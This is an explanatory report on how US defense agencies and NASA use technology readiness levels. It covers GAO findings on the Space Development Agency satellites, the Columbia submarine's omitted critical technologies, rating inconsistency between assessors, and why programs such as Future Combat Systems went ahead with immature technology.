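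The missile-tracking demonstration in Tranche 0 also fell short of the eventual job. The agency says its satellites tracked a short-range ballistic missile through its flight and sent down the data. But operators had set when the satellite started recording, and the raw data took days to reach the ground. Tranche 1 satellites are supposed to detect a launch automatically, calculate the missile's path on board, and report it in close to real time. To avoid delaying the launch, one contractor had launched its Tranche 0 satellites without their onboard data-processing software. The first satellite received it in March 2025, after almost two years in orbit.

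### The replies and what happened next

The agency can make a reasonable case for moving quickly. An earlier missile-warning program, the Space Based Infrared System, cost 261 percent more than its original estimate, and its first satellite launched nine years late. With a new tranche every two years, the agency can respond sooner to new threats and replace a disappointing satellite after five years instead of keeping it for 14. Immature technology should therefore do less damage than in a program with only a few expensive satellites.

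That argument works only if the agency and its contractors can apply what they learn from each tranche to the next. Officials told GAO that the tranches were independent and that a delay in one wouldn't delay the next, so lessons often come too late to use. One contractor said it couldn't apply what it learned about data processing in Tranche 0 to Tranches 1 and 2 because it had already received the materials for them. The agency awarded the first Tranche 1 satellite contracts in early 2022, more than a year before any Tranche 0 satellite reached orbit. Even if a fast schedule justifies accepting a low TRL, it doesn't raise the TRL.

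GAO's 2026 report recommended a formal readiness assessment of the new critical technologies in each tranche, starting with Tranche 3. The department agreed to this and four other recommendations, and agreed only in part to a sixth, about collecting cost data from contractors. The agency had already awarded contracts worth about $3.5 billion for 72 Tranche 3 tracking satellites when the department formally replied in January 2026.

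In July 2026, GAO found that the agency was still reporting no formal assessments of technology risk and leaving the contractors to make informal ones. GAO gathered much of its information around the time the department made its promise, so this isn't strong evidence that the department broke it. The Tranche 3 assessment will be a better test.

The first launch of Tranche 1 tracking satellites slipped by 13 months, to May 2026 at the earliest. It's unclear how much of that delay came from immature technology. GAO found that unplanned work on modified parts added to the delays. Agency officials blamed shortages of laser terminals and sensor payloads, along with the complexity of putting everything together, and acknowledged that software problems contributed. Some of the supply problems may also have been technical, since a component that several contractors used had to be redesigned and retested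 after the design reviews.

In July 2026, a rocket carried more satellites for the network into orbit after a pause in launches, according to Scully (2026) in *SpaceX Rocket Delivers Satellites for Military's New Missile Warning/Tracking System*. That month, the agency ordered 36 more missile-tracking satellites from two companies for up to $1.75 billion, according to Dinner (2026) in *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*. The agency had estimated that the first operational demonstration of the Tranche 1 tracking satellites would be in January 2027.

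### A program office that checked

The Army handled its contractors' ratings differently in Maneuver Short Range Air Defense Increment 3 (M-SHORAD Increment 3). This program is developing an interceptor to replace the Stinger, a short-range anti-aircraft missile. Like the satellite programs, it uses the middle tier of acquisition. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin are building competing prototypes, and the Army plans to choose one after an operational assessment in late fiscal year 2027.

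The program office assessed every critical technology itself and found that some were less mature than the contractors had reported. Officials told GAO they couldn't say for certain why the ratings differed, but they thought the contractors might have interpreted the levels less strictly. The competition gives both companies a reason to rate their technologies generously, but the difference could also be an honest disagreement about what the definitions require.

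GAO doesn't report the ratings, the number of technologies in dispute or the size of the gaps, so the case can't show how much contractors typically overrate their work. It does show that a program office can find a discrepancy when it looks for one. The office's lower ratings are fairly credible because they made its program look worse, and accepting the contractors' ratings would have better protected its schedule.

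The check gave the Army a more cautious picture of its technology, but the plan still leaves little room for problems. The program reported that none of its critical technologies was fully mature. Officials expect all of them to be mature by the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2028, two quarters after production is planned to start.

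## How have programs looked ready by leaving technologies out of the assessment?

The Army office developing the Stinger's replacement could correct its contractors' ratings because every critical technology had one. When a program leaves a technology off its list of critical technologies, nobody has to rate it, so the assessment can miss the program's biggest risks even if every rating is accurate. GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (2017) describes how this happened in one of the Navy's most important programs.

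### Two technologies on the list, four off it

The Navy plans to replace 14 Ohio-class submarines with 12 of the new Columbia class. The Department of Defense intends to put up to 70 percent of the country's nuclear warheads on submarines of this kind. In 2017 the Navy expected to spend $128 billion developing and buying the Columbia class. Navy officials said at the time that they couldn't keep the Ohio submarines in service longer than already planned, so the Navy needed the first Columbia on patrol by fiscal year 2031.

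The Navy's 2015 readiness assessment named two critical technologies. One was a system that removes carbon dioxide from the air on board, and the other was the Stern Area System, whose details are secret. GAO found four more that met its criteria:

- **The electric drive**, officially the Integrated Power System. Other current US submarines use steam to turn the propulsion machinery through gears. On Columbia, the steam generates electricity, which runs a motor.
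- **The nuclear reactor**, which has to last for the submarine's whole life of 42.5 years without refueling, almost ten years longer than the Navy's current reactors. If it falls short, the Navy will need extra submarines to cover for those in maintenance, at a cost of billions of dollars.
- **The propulsor**, which does the job of a propeller, together with its shaft, its bearings and a new X-shaped arrangement of rudders.
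- **The missile compartment**, which holds and launches the missiles. The United Kingdom will use the same design.

### Three definitions of "critical"

The Navy's team used a narrower definition of a critical technology than either GAO or the Department of Defense:

| Whose definition | A technology is critical if |
|---|---|
| GAO, 2016 | it is new and the system needs it to meet performance requirements, *or* it poses a major risk to cost, schedule or performance during design or demonstration |
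| Department of Defense, 2011 | it may pose a major technological risk during development |
| Navy, for Columbia, 2015 | it is a "technology development effort", *and* the system needs it to meet operational requirements or the program needs it to meet cost and schedule goals, *and* it is new and unproven or has a new and unproven use |

A technology can qualify for assessment in either of two ways under GAO's definition, but it has to pass three tests under the Navy's. The Navy never defined the term "technology development effort," which appears in the first test.

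The Navy's team agreed that the electric drive affected operational requirements and that its use was new and unproven. The team left the drive off the list only because of this extra condition, having decided that the drive was not a technology development effort.

The team also decided that the propulsor was not a technology development effort, but other documents from the same program office had used that label for the propulsor's performance and the stern around it. Without a definition of the term, an outsider can't check which was right. The propulsor did not meet a second criterion for inclusion in the assessment either, because the team considered its use new but not unproven.

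The team also left out the reactor, because it assessed only technologies that belonged to the Columbia program office. The reactor belonged to Naval Reactors, the Navy's nuclear propulsion organization, which told GAO that it doesn't conduct readiness assessments and manages its technology through a different process. Nor did the team evaluate the missile compartment, which another Navy office was developing. Neither omission resulted from the definition. A better definition might have put the electric drive and the propulsor on the list, but adding the reactor would have required changing the rule about whose technology counted.

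### What the short list changed

A technology left off an assessment's list gets no TRL. The Department of Defense relied on the Navy's assessment when it certified to Congress, at Milestone B in January 2017, that the $128 billion submarine program's technologies had reached TRL 6. The Stern Area System was only at TRL 4, so the department waived the requirement for it. That left the carbon dioxide system, which purifies the submarine's air, as the only listed technology that had to meet the standard.

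A full list might not have changed the result for every technology. Naval Reactors officials told GAO in 2017 that the electric drive was at TRL 6, which would have met the law's standard but not GAO's. The propulsor probably hadn't reached TRL 6, because the Navy was still choosing between two designs and hadn't tested a prototype that represented the final one. If the propulsor had been on the list, the department would probably have needed a second waiver, and the law would have required it to tell Congress.

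Congress could have learned the same things about the other technologies as the Navy had worked out for the Stern Area System, which had a readiness rating and a plan in case it failed. Existing equipment could replace two of the system's three components, although the submarine would then miss some of its requirements. The third had no substitute, so the Navy would leave it out.

In its own documents, the Navy described the unlisted electric drive, propulsor and missile compartment as key technical efforts and set out plans to reduce their risks, but its formal report to Congress didn't cover those risks. The next required report wasn't due until after a review in May 2020. By then the Navy would already have asked for another $8.7 billion to build the first submarine. Congress closed this gap in December 2017, just before GAO published its findings, by requiring earlier reports.

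The normal checks on the list didn't get the missing technologies added. Navy managers and technical staff made up the expert team, and the Department of Defense had approved the plan for the assessment. The department's research and engineering office could recommend additions, but it used the Navy's assessment as a key input to its own opinion. A reviewer who starts from a program's list can easily check its ratings but needs much more knowledge of the submarine to notice what is missing.

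### The Navy's case

The department told GAO that the program had met every legal and departmental standard for maturity. It cited a 2011 memorandum under which assessments should cover only technology maturity, "as opposed to engineering and integration risk".

Someone could reasonably argue that the science behind Columbia's electric drive and reactor was settled and that the Navy only had to build the equipment at full size. Naval Reactors officials said that engineers had been developing and testing the type of motor in the electric drive for 20 years, and that a smaller prototype had confirmed the design. They had also run a similar reactor on land for many years.

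But the memorandum also told programs to use the department's own definition of a critical technology, which was broader than the Navy's. Neither the memorandum nor the Navy's assessment explained how to distinguish technology risk from engineering risk.

The Navy's experience with another electric drive suggests that it is hard to decide which technologies an assessment can leave out. For the Zumwalt destroyer, the Navy tested only half of the ship's power and propulsion system on land. It discovered performance problems much later, when the crew ran the installed system at full power. For Columbia, the Navy planned to test a full-size drive at full power on land between 2018 and 2020, and GAO expected this to prevent a repeat. The test was sensible, but it also implies that the Navy still had something important to learn about the drive.

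The department also objected that GAO's criteria would make nearly every system on a submarine critical. GAO disagreed, but the second half of its definition is very broad. A system can qualify because it might arrive late, even if nothing about it is new. GAO concluded that the missile compartment was not new, but counted it as critical because late delivery would hold up the hull and because US industry hadn't built a submarine missile tube since the early 1990s. Those are serious risks, but they mostly concern production, which TRLs don't measure. GAO's case is much stronger for the electric drive, the reactor and the propulsor.

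Finally, the department argued that nobody could demonstrate some systems at TRL 7 before the submarine was in the water. GAO accepted that testing at sea was sometimes impractical and said a land test could be enough if the prototype was close to the final design. The department had also put the propulsor at TRL 9 because Virginia-class attack submarines already used a similar one. GAO rejected that rating because Columbia's propulsor would have a different size, weight and rotation speed, and the Navy hadn't finished designing it. The Space Development Agency made much the same mistake with its commercial satellite parts.

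The department's current definition is closer to GAO's. Under its February 2025 guidebook, which GAO quotes, a technology is critical if the system depends on it to meet operational requirements and if it is new, has a new application, or is in an area of major technological risk. The electric drive would clearly qualify, since the Navy's team had agreed that its use was new and affected operational requirements.

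### Did the missing technologies delay the submarine?

The first submarine, the *District of Columbia*, was due in October 2027. By July 2025 the program estimated that it was running at least 18 months late, and its official delivery estimate is March 2029. Most of the evidence suggests that something other than immature technology caused the delay, so the omissions in 2015 probably did not hide its cause.

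Explanations for the Columbia submarine's delays have been fairly consistent over the years. Bloomberg Government's *General Dynamics Sees Delays on Columbia Sub Design, GAO Says* reported that late detailed designs were holding up orders for materials before construction began. In January 2023, GAO attributed the delays to problems with design, materials and quality. In an internal assessment, the Navy blamed contractors for delivering the bow section and the power generators late, according to Bloomberg News' *US Nuclear-Missile Sub Delayed Up to 16 Months Over Bow, Generators* (2024). Later that year, GAO again listed late materials and design work among the causes.

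Two of these problems could be connected to the missing technologies. The first is the late generators. 19FortyFive also mentions late steam turbines, which Columbia's electric drive needs to produce its power. But the Navy complained about late delivery, which can happen with a mature product, and every nuclear submarine needs generators of some kind.

The late design work is a more plausible link, because GAO had predicted something like it in 2017. Designers were using provisional figures for the size, weight and power needs of unfinished components, so they might have to redesign parts of the submarine once they had the real figures. This had happened on the earlier Seawolf submarine, whose combat system didn't fit the space reserved for it. However, General Dynamics, the lead shipbuilder, responded to the late designs by adding design staff, and in 2026 the Columbia program was still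 trying to rebuild a weakened design and engineering workforce. This suggests that the company had too few designers, regardless of how mature the technology was.

The electric drive had one clear setback. In February 2017, the month after Milestone B, Naval Reactors learned of a manufacturing defect in the first full-size motor built to the production design. The supplier needed up to nine months to repair it, and the Navy had to plan its first land tests around a smaller motor. This used up some of the program's spare time, but full construction wasn't planned to start for more than three years. A readiness assessment probably wouldn't have predicted a manufacturing defect.

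The best evidence for other causes is the Virginia class, which the same two shipbuilders have built for more than two decades. Two Virginia submarines that the Navy received in 2025 were each more than three years late. GAO attributes the delays to late materials and a shortage of experienced workers, problems that Columbia would probably have had even if all of its technology had been proven. The Navy also set an optimistic schedule for Columbia from the start, allowing 84 months for construction, much less than it had needed for any recent first-of-class submarine.

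The recent recovery fits this explanation. By November 2025 the shipbuilders had moved all the major sections of the submarine to Groton, Connecticut, where General Dynamics had workers to spare. The submarine is back on track for delivery in 2028 after work rates more than doubled, according to *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026). Faster work would have helped much less if the shipbuilders had been waiting for an unfinished technology.

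Still, nobody can rule out that the technologies left out of the assessment contributed to the problems. GAO found that neither the Navy nor the shipbuilder fully understood why they had arisen (Defense One, 2024). The electric drive, reactor and propulsor also have yet to work together in a Columbia submarine at sea, so problems that appear only there could still emerge. *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines* (Ceder, 2026) reported in July that the Navy had nonetheless ordered five more Columbia submarines.

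### Programs with no list at all

GAO has counted 11 middle-tier programs since 2018 that started without identifying any critical technologies. At the time, they also had no plans to identify any later in their middle-tier work.

An empty list can be correct, for example when a program buys an existing product and uses it in the usual way. But GAO found that some of the 11 programs (it doesn't say how many) later identified critical technologies that needed more development, so their lists should not have been empty.

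Missing lists can also make the middle tier look more mature than it is. GAO reports that 18 of 40 middle-tier programs, or 45 percent, started with immature technology between 2018 and 2025. It doesn't say whether the 40 include the 11 programs without a list. If they do, programs that hadn't looked for immature technology are counted as if they had looked and found none. Among only the 29 programs that had a list, the share would be 18 of 29, or 62 percent.

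GAO names only one of the 11 programs, the XM30, an armored vehicle that will carry infantry into battle and replace the Army's Bradley. The Army designated it a middle-tier program in 2018 but didn't name its critical technologies until about seven years later. It then named 16, two of which were immature: a high-voltage battery that has to deliver a lot of power for its size, and a combined starter motor and generator.

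The delay is a little less extreme than it sounds. The Army first committed money to the XM30's middle-tier work in 2021, and the Pentagon counts the five-year limit from that date. The Army also planned five phases, with early work on requirements and design before anyone built a prototype. A complete list of components was hardly possible before the vehicle had a design, but the Army could have made a provisional list and updated it as the two competing contractors, General Dynamics and American Rheinmetall, developed their designs.

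When GAO reviewed the XM30 in 2026, the vehicle had completed its critical design review, but the contractors were still making prototypes of the two immature technologies. They expected to test them late in fiscal year 2026. If the battery turns out larger or heavier than planned, they may have to change the vehicle's design. GAO warned that naming critical technologies so late raises the risk of redesign, extra cost and delay. Program officials said that the vehicle was on track and that testing the prototypes with soldiers would inform the final design.

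The department's November 2025 acquisition strategy includes a goal of using lists of critical technologies to help oversee middle-tier programs. But according to GAO, the strategy also suggests that readiness assessments for rapid prototyping programs could focus solely on integration. That nearly reverses the 2011 memorandum, which directed programs to leave integration risk out of their assessments. A program that followed the suggestion literally could check whether its parts work together without first rating whether each new part works.

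## Would two assessors give the same technology the same level?

NASA's experience suggests that two assessors would not reliably give the same technology the same level. Its staff found that ratings varied between research centers and between review boards. It is much less clear how far apart two careful assessors usually are, because the ratings from a NASA exercise that came close to testing this were kept confidential.

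Ratings can vary because assessors are biased or because they disagree. Bias might lead every company bidding for a contract to rate its sensor one level too high. But even three assessors with nothing to gain might put the same sensor at TRL 5, 6 and 7 because they read the definitions differently. Using outside assessors reduces bias but doesn't make the definitions clearer. When the Army rated some M-SHORAD Increment 3 technologies lower than its contractors had, officials couldn't say for certain whether the cause was bias or disagreement.

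Disagreement can also lead to bias, even if no assessor exaggerates, when someone chooses which rating to report. Suppose honest assessors are equally likely to give a technology TRL 5, 6 or 7, for an average of 6. A manager who consults three of them and reports the highest rating will report 6.7 on average, and will report TRL 7 about 70 percent of the time.

### What NASA found

In 2014, the offices of NASA's chief engineer and chief technologist began studying how the whole agency used TRLs. A panel on planetary science had already asked for a more consistent and accurate process, and NASA had surveyed all its centers. *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) lists the problems NASA was trying to fix. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of that list.

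| Problem | Bias or disagreement? |
|---|---|
| Technologists overestimated readiness | Bias upward |
| Flight projects were too cautious | Bias downward |
| Proposal review boards rated differently from one competition to the next | Probably disagreement |
| Ratings varied between NASA centers | Could be either |
| Assessors rated technology against unclear requirements, for example when it had qualified for Earth orbit but not for the surface of Mars | Disagreement |

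The raters' interests could explain the first two problems. A technologist wants a mission to adopt the technology, while a flight project has to deal with the consequences if the technology fails. The review boards provide better evidence of disagreement because they had no obvious stake in a high or low rating.

Beauchamp and Frerking give no figures, so their list doesn't show how common or how large the differences were. They had also written a rating guideline for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 2016, so they already believed the old practice needed fixing.

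Some ratings come with too little explanation for a second assessor to check. NASA's *Major TRL Weaknesses* (2018), a list of common faults in mission proposals, cites proposals that said an institution had determined that a technology was at TRL 6 but didn't explain how. In *Technology Maturity Assessment Process Recommendations Version 1.0*, Thompson, Frankford and colleagues (2022) found that the Air Force Research Laboratory had no systematic way of assessing its technologies and no documented verification of the assessments it did make.

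### Fourteen instruments

To measure agreement directly, a researcher would give several assessors the same evidence, keep them apart and compare their ratings. NASA's Earth science staff did something similar in 2013 but didn't keep the assessors apart.

The exercise began after NASA's Earth Science Division, while trying to compare possible missions in 2011, noticed "significant inconsistencies" in how instrument teams had rated their own early designs, according to Leete, Romero and colleagues in *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions*. The teams had used informal methods and applied the definitions inconsistently.

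The division then put 14 instruments from three planned missions through a common process. Each team rated its own instrument using a standard spreadsheet. Reviewers from several NASA centers then met with each team, went through its answers and recommended specific changes. The final ratings ranged from TRL 4 to TRL 7.

Leete and colleagues don't report how many ratings changed or by how much, because the results were sensitive for the competing teams. Even with those numbers, the exercise couldn't have shown how often independent assessors agree, because the reviewers saw each team's rating before giving their own opinion, and members of the reviewing group had helped the teams fill in the spreadsheet.

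A proper test would also have to account for agreement by chance. If assessors put almost everything at TRL 5 or 6, two people choosing between those levels at random would agree half the time. Without such a test, there is no good basis for giving a rating a margin of error, such as plus or minus one level.

### What users say

People who work with TRLs don't single out subjectivity as their biggest problem. For *Technology readiness levels* (2020), Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues first interviewed 19 employees at seven organizations. The interviews and earlier literature yielded a list of 15 problems, which Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) then put to a larger group in *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*.

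The researchers sent the survey to about 5,370 members of a systems engineering society and also posted it online. Of the 190 responses, 167 were usable, and 113 people completed the ranking. Each of these 113 people saw 15 sets of five problems and chose the most and least critical in each set. Every problem appeared five times, so its score could range from 5 (always the most critical) to −5 (always the least).

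| Problem | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TRLs don't cover how parts work together | 1 | 1.83 |
| It's unclear how to rate a proven system after a change to its parts or environment | 3 | 1.30 |
| The levels are imprecise | 6 | 0.35 |
| Ratings are subjective | 9 | 0.15 |
| There's no agreed way to display the results | 15 | −2.67 |

Users were divided about subjectivity. They chose it as the most critical problem 123 times and as the least critical 106 times, so its ninth place doesn't mean they thought it was harmless. Tomaschek and colleagues say that the scores in the middle of the list are too close together, and the answers too varied, to rank those problems. Users clearly thought the third-place problem was important, and it can also make assessors disagree.

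The survey measured opinions about TRLs, which may not reflect how reliable the ratings are. An engineer who never sees a second rating of the same technology has little chance to notice disagreement. *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data* (Jackson, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes TRLs as easy to determine from well-defined parameters, but this isn't strong evidence of agreement either, because two people can each find a technology easy to rate and still give it different levels.

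### Where judgment comes in

Assessors have to decide which test conditions count as a "relevant environment" or an "operational environment", and GAO's *TRA Guide* warns that such terms often mean different things to different organizations. Even NASA's teaching example is open to argument. It describes a navigation system that helps a spacecraft land on Mars by matching pictures taken during descent to a map made from orbit. In 2015, engineers tested a prototype on a helicopter, which earned TRL 6, and then used it to land a small rocket, which earned TRL 7. Both tests took place on Earth, but Beauchamp and Frerking define the operational environment for space equipment as space or the planet itself.

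A strict assessor would have stopped at TRL 6. A more generous one could reply that the rocket test covered the hard part, using the camera to steer to a precise landing. The system worked when NASA's rover landed on Mars in 2021, so the generous rating did no harm, but nobody could have known that in 2015.

Assessors also have to decide whether the test hardware is close enough to the final product. In another of NASA's examples, engineers plan a six-meter telescope with a mirror made of several petals. They test one-meter mirrors at the telescope's operating temperature and calculate how the full mirror would perform. This work qualifies as TRL 5, but assessors have to judge whether the calculation can be trusted at six times the width. Beauchamp and Frerking acknowledge that scaling, an idea borrowed from wind tunnel tests of model aircraft, is sometimes hard to apply to science missions.

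The third decision is whether a proven part keeps its level when its use changes. GAO says the part may need a new assessment if its form, function, environment or manufacturing process has changed. NASA separates "new technology" from "standard engineering", which covers new designs that stay within the limits of similar designs already proven in space-like conditions. Only new technology gets a TRL, so two assessors may disagree about whether to rate the part at all.

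The gap can be large, as it was when GAO rejected the Department of Defense's TRL 9 for the Columbia submarine's propulsor.

### One test report, two ratings

Suppose the builders of the wildfire sensor fly a test version on a borrowed satellite for three months. Their report includes these facts:

- The sensor found 46 of the 50 fires that ground crews had confirmed.
- The test satellite flew at 400 kilometers. The real one will fly at 700 kilometers, where radiation is stronger.
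- The test lens was half as wide as the final one will be.
- The electronics box was 40 percent heavier than planned. The builders have calculated that the lighter box will stay cool enough, but they haven't built it.

Maria gives the sensor TRL 7. She uses NASA's description of a prototype, which must be representative of the final design, with the effects of scaling understood. The final lens will be twice as wide, so it will collect four times as much light. The greater distance will cut the light from a small fire to about a third, so the final sensor should receive about 30 percent more light than the test version did. She also counts the test orbit as the operational environment because the sensor observed real fires from space.

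Tom gives it TRL 5. He uses the standard in GAO's table of evidence, which requires a prototype near the final design in performance, weight and volume. Because the sensor has no heavy cooler, he considers temperature the main risk. A heavier box warms up more slowly, so the problem he is most worried about may not have shown up in the test. He also thinks the weaker radiation made the orbit only a relevant environment.

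Maria and Tom agree on every fact in the report. Their ratings depend on how they answer two questions:

| | The test orbit was operational | The test orbit was only relevant |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware was close enough to the final design | TRL 7 (Maria) | TRL 6 |
| The hardware was not close enough | TRL 5 | TRL 5 (Tom) |

The table shows that the hardware matters more than the orbit. Tom would still say TRL 5 if he changed his mind about the orbit, but TRL 6 if he accepted the hardware. The builders could therefore settle much of the argument by making the lighter box and testing it in a vacuum chamber, without paying for another flight.

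Averaging their ratings would be a mistake because it would hide Tom's concern about the temperature. The average is TRL 6, which is high enough for GAO to count a satellite technology as mature. GAO advises assessors and the program manager to agree beforehand on what evidence a level requires. If they still can't agree on a rating, the report should give the evidence for both sides.

### Fixed questions

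Several agencies, including the Air Force and the Department of Energy, have tried to make ratings more consistent by using TRL calculators, which work out a level from each assessor's answers to the same set of questions. Supporters told GAO that calculators make the process repeatable and technologies easier to compare. Other experts worried that assessors would tick boxes instead of thinking critically about the evidence.

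The spreadsheet NASA used for the 14 instruments works similarly. The team lists the instrument's parts, marks those that involve new technology, and answers questions about each of them. The team can claim a level only if it answers yes to every question for that level. As in GAO's method, the least mature part limits the level of the whole system.

Requiring a yes to every question discourages a team from overlooking a weak part, but it can also magnify small disagreements. If a technology deserves a yes on all ten questions for a level, and each assessor has a 5 percent chance of wrongly answering no to each, only about 60 percent of assessors will award the level. Two assessors will reach the same result only about 52 percent of the time. Real mistakes would probably cluster on a few ambiguous questions, which would make agreement more common. The rule at least makes ratings more cautious,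 which is useful when the people answering want a high rating.

Fixed questions also don't help much if people disagree about what the words in them mean. If a calculator included the question of whether the wildfire sensor's builders had tested a representative prototype, Maria would answer yes and Tom would answer no. Under NASA's 2020 guide, assessors consider the hardware, the analysis and the test environment separately, which should at least make it easier to see where they disagree.

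Leete and colleagues also found that teams filled in the spreadsheet in very different amounts of detail, and that their justifications were informal and didn't usually cite test reports. Reviewers couldn't understand unfamiliar instruments from the spreadsheet alone, so they asked later teams for a presentation as well. In a couple of cases, the reviewers then became so interested in the design that they started trying to solve its engineering problems.

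NASA removed software levels from its guide because the software community had no standard way of using them. This avoids one source of inconsistency but also removes a possible warning. The clearest sign of trouble in the Space Development Agency's Tranche 1 satellites was a contractor's TRL 4 rating for its flight software.

### Is a rough scale good enough?

TRLs can be useful even if assessors sometimes disagree. The electronics industry group iNEMI describes them as shorthand for a "subjective, but expert, view" of how mature a technology is. GAO values them partly because they give technology developers, managers and officials a common language. If Maria says TRL 7 and Tom says TRL 5, they have a reason to compare their assumptions, and the temperature problem is likely to come up, whereas they might have missed it if both had called the sensor "promising".

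This is a good defense of TRLs as a way to start a discussion, but it works less well when a program must reach a particular level to get funding. In the survey by Tomaschek and colleagues, 80 percent of respondents said their work involved TRL 6, more than for any other level. TRL 6 is also the legal standard at Milestone B, so a difference of one level can decide whether a program needs a waiver.

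Leete and colleagues recommend more checking as the stakes rise. They consider a self-assessment and a small review panel adequate for an early design, but they want an independent assessment before a team claims TRL 6 for an expensive space mission. That would help with bias, but Maria and Tom could both be independent and disagree, so the official making the decision would still need to read their reasons.

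## Why do agencies go ahead with technology they know is immature?

Agencies mostly go ahead because they expect the technology to mature on time, and because the people involved gain more from starting than from waiting. In the clearest example, the Army told the Pentagon that most of the critical technologies in its Future Combat Systems (FCS) program were immature, and the Pentagon approved the program anyway.

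### Approved "with caution"

FCS was the largest acquisition the Army had ever planned, according to RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a history the Army commissioned. The Army wanted to equip whole brigades with new vehicles, drones, robots and sensors, all linked by a wireless network. Its heavy forces took too long to deploy, and its light forces lacked firepower. The new vehicles had to weigh about 19 tons, light enough for a C-130 transport plane. Because the armor would be thin, crews would rely on the network to find the enemy first and on an "active protection system" to destroy incoming rockets.

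This design depended on several unproven technologies at once. If the network, the active protection system and the armor each defeat 80 percent of the threats that reach them, 8 in every 1,000 get through all three. If each layer performs 10 percent worse, defeating 72 percent, about 22 get through, nearly three times as many. These numbers are invented, but GAO raised the same concern in 2008 about small shortfalls in all three layers.

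The Army began the work in 2000 with DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. They planned to spend about six years on technology and start formal development in 2006. DARPA's director publicly called even that schedule aggressive. In September 2001, Army officials proposed starting formal development in 2003 instead, so that the first unit could be operational by 2010, and the Army agreed.

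An independent team found in early 2003 that only seven of the 31 critical technologies had reached TRL 6. The Pentagon's research and engineering director agreed "with caution" and asked for plans to reduce the risk in the other 24. GAO had suggested splitting up the program, allowing more time or demonstrating more of the technology first. But in May 2003 the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Pete Aldridge, approved the program just before retiring, according to Nextgov's *Army moves on transformation* (2003). The program's estimated cost was $77.8 billion in 2003 dollars.

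The Pentagon had told the Army to report back in November 2004, but by then the Army was restructuring the program, and the follow-up slipped to June 2005. Many officials told RAND that the follow-up mattered little compared with the restructuring, and RAND found that it didn't revisit the problem of immature technology. An independent team had rated the technologies again in 2004 and reported no "show-stoppers". RAND's interviews suggest that such teams were only partly effective, because it was sometimes unclear what evidence a given TRL required.

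### Five years and $12 billion later

In March 2008, GAO reported that the Army's Future Combat Systems program was almost five years and $12 billion into development, yet 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still below TRL 7. Twelve were also below TRL 6, the Army's lower standard for maturity.

| Number of critical technologies | Start of development, 2003 | August 2006 | July 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
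| TRL 7 or higher | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| TRL 6 | 10 | 34 | 30 |
| TRL 5 or lower | 42 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 52 | 46 | 44 |

GAO's total for 2003 is higher than the 31 technologies in the original assessment, probably because the Army later split its list into narrower items. By either count, only about a fifth of the technologies had reached TRL 6 when development started.

The number of technologies at TRL 6 or above fell between 2006 and 2007 because the Army dropped some that were nearly mature and lowered its ratings of others. For example, it had rated the active protection system at TRL 6 based on a design it then rejected. The design it chose was only at TRL 5.

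The Army's forecasts were much less accurate than its ratings. In 2003 it expected every technology to reach TRL 6 by 2006, and later forecasts moved the date for almost all of them to 2009. It also expected 39 of the 44 to still be at TRL 6 in 2011, and all of them to reach TRL 7 by the production decision in 2013. Even perfectly accurate TRLs would have left room for this optimism, since they don't forecast progress.

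The Army was also more optimistic about cost than outside analysts. A Pentagon cost group and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, both estimated costs well above the Army's $160.9 billion. The Army rejected those estimates and said it would cut features if necessary to stay within its limit on development costs. Its estimate of the software needed had grown from about 32 million lines of code to 95 million, although part of the last increase came from counting operating system software it had previously left out.

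Most of the technologies reached TRL 6 by 2009, about three years later than the Army first forecast. In March of that year, GAO found that some still had not.

### What ended in 2009 and what ended in 2011

The Pentagon cancelled FCS in June 2009, after spending an estimated $18 billion, and ended work on the manned vehicles. Some accounts date the end to 2011 because the Army kept several smaller pieces, including a drone, ground sensors and a missile launcher. These proved unreliable in a September 2009 test. By March 2011 the Army had cancelled several of them and abandoned a planned second batch, according to GAO.

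Immature technology explains only part of the $18 billion. RAND also blames the rushed schedule and an enormous set of requirements that the Army had barely analyzed. The Army had designed FCS mainly for battles against other states and was slow to adapt it to the roadside bombs its soldiers faced in Iraq. In 2005 the program's estimated cost rose from $77.8 billion to $120.2 billion, and the program office attributed at least 90 percent of the increase to the Army's own changes, such as restoring systems it had earlier deferred.

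### The Ford-class carrier

The Navy took a similar risk with the aircraft carrier USS *Gerald R. Ford*, the first of its class. The ship has an electromagnetic launch system instead of the usual steam catapults, new arresting gear to stop landing aircraft, and new electromagnetic elevators to lift weapons to the flight deck. The Navy ordered the ship in 2008, but the launch system didn't launch an aircraft until 2010, at a test site on land, and the arresting gear didn't stop one until 2016.

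The Navy received the ship in May 2017, more than a year and a half late. It cost about $13 billion, up from an early estimate of $10.5 billion. None of its 11 weapons elevators was ready, and the shipbuilder didn't finish the last one until December 2021. The first ship of a class often costs more than planned for other reasons, so the new equipment probably explains only part of the overrun.

The *Ford* made its first full deployment in 2023 and has deployed again since. But in 2025 the Navy delayed delivery of the second ship, the *John F. Kennedy*, from July of that year to March 2027, partly because of its arresting gear and elevators.

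The Navy had less room to change its plans than the Army. It had designed the *Ford* without steam catapults, so returning to them would have meant redesigning much of the ship. When the Pentagon cancelled FCS, the Army still had its existing vehicles.

### Promising enough to get started

An agency is more likely to fund a project that promises a lot for a low price, so the project's advocates have a reason to play down its difficulty. Michael Griffin, then the head of NASA, said in 2008 that mission advocates had often done this to get initial funding. He added that a mission is nearly impossible to cancel once it has begun.

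NASA's inspector general, Martin, quoted that speech in his 2018 testimony to Congress, *NASA Cost and Schedule Overruns*. For a 2012 report on the agency's overruns, his office had interviewed 85 people, including senior leaders, project managers and outsiders. The office found a "culture of optimism" in which managers often underestimated the work needed to mature critical technologies and assumed that most risks would never materialize.

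Many managers also admitted that they expected more money if a large project ran over budget. People at NASA called this the "Hubble Psychology". In 1977 NASA estimated that the Hubble Space Telescope would cost $200 million to develop, but it cost about $1.2 billion. Its mirror was flawed, and the missions to repair and service it added billions more. Hubble then became one of NASA's greatest successes, which taught people that good science would make up for overspending.

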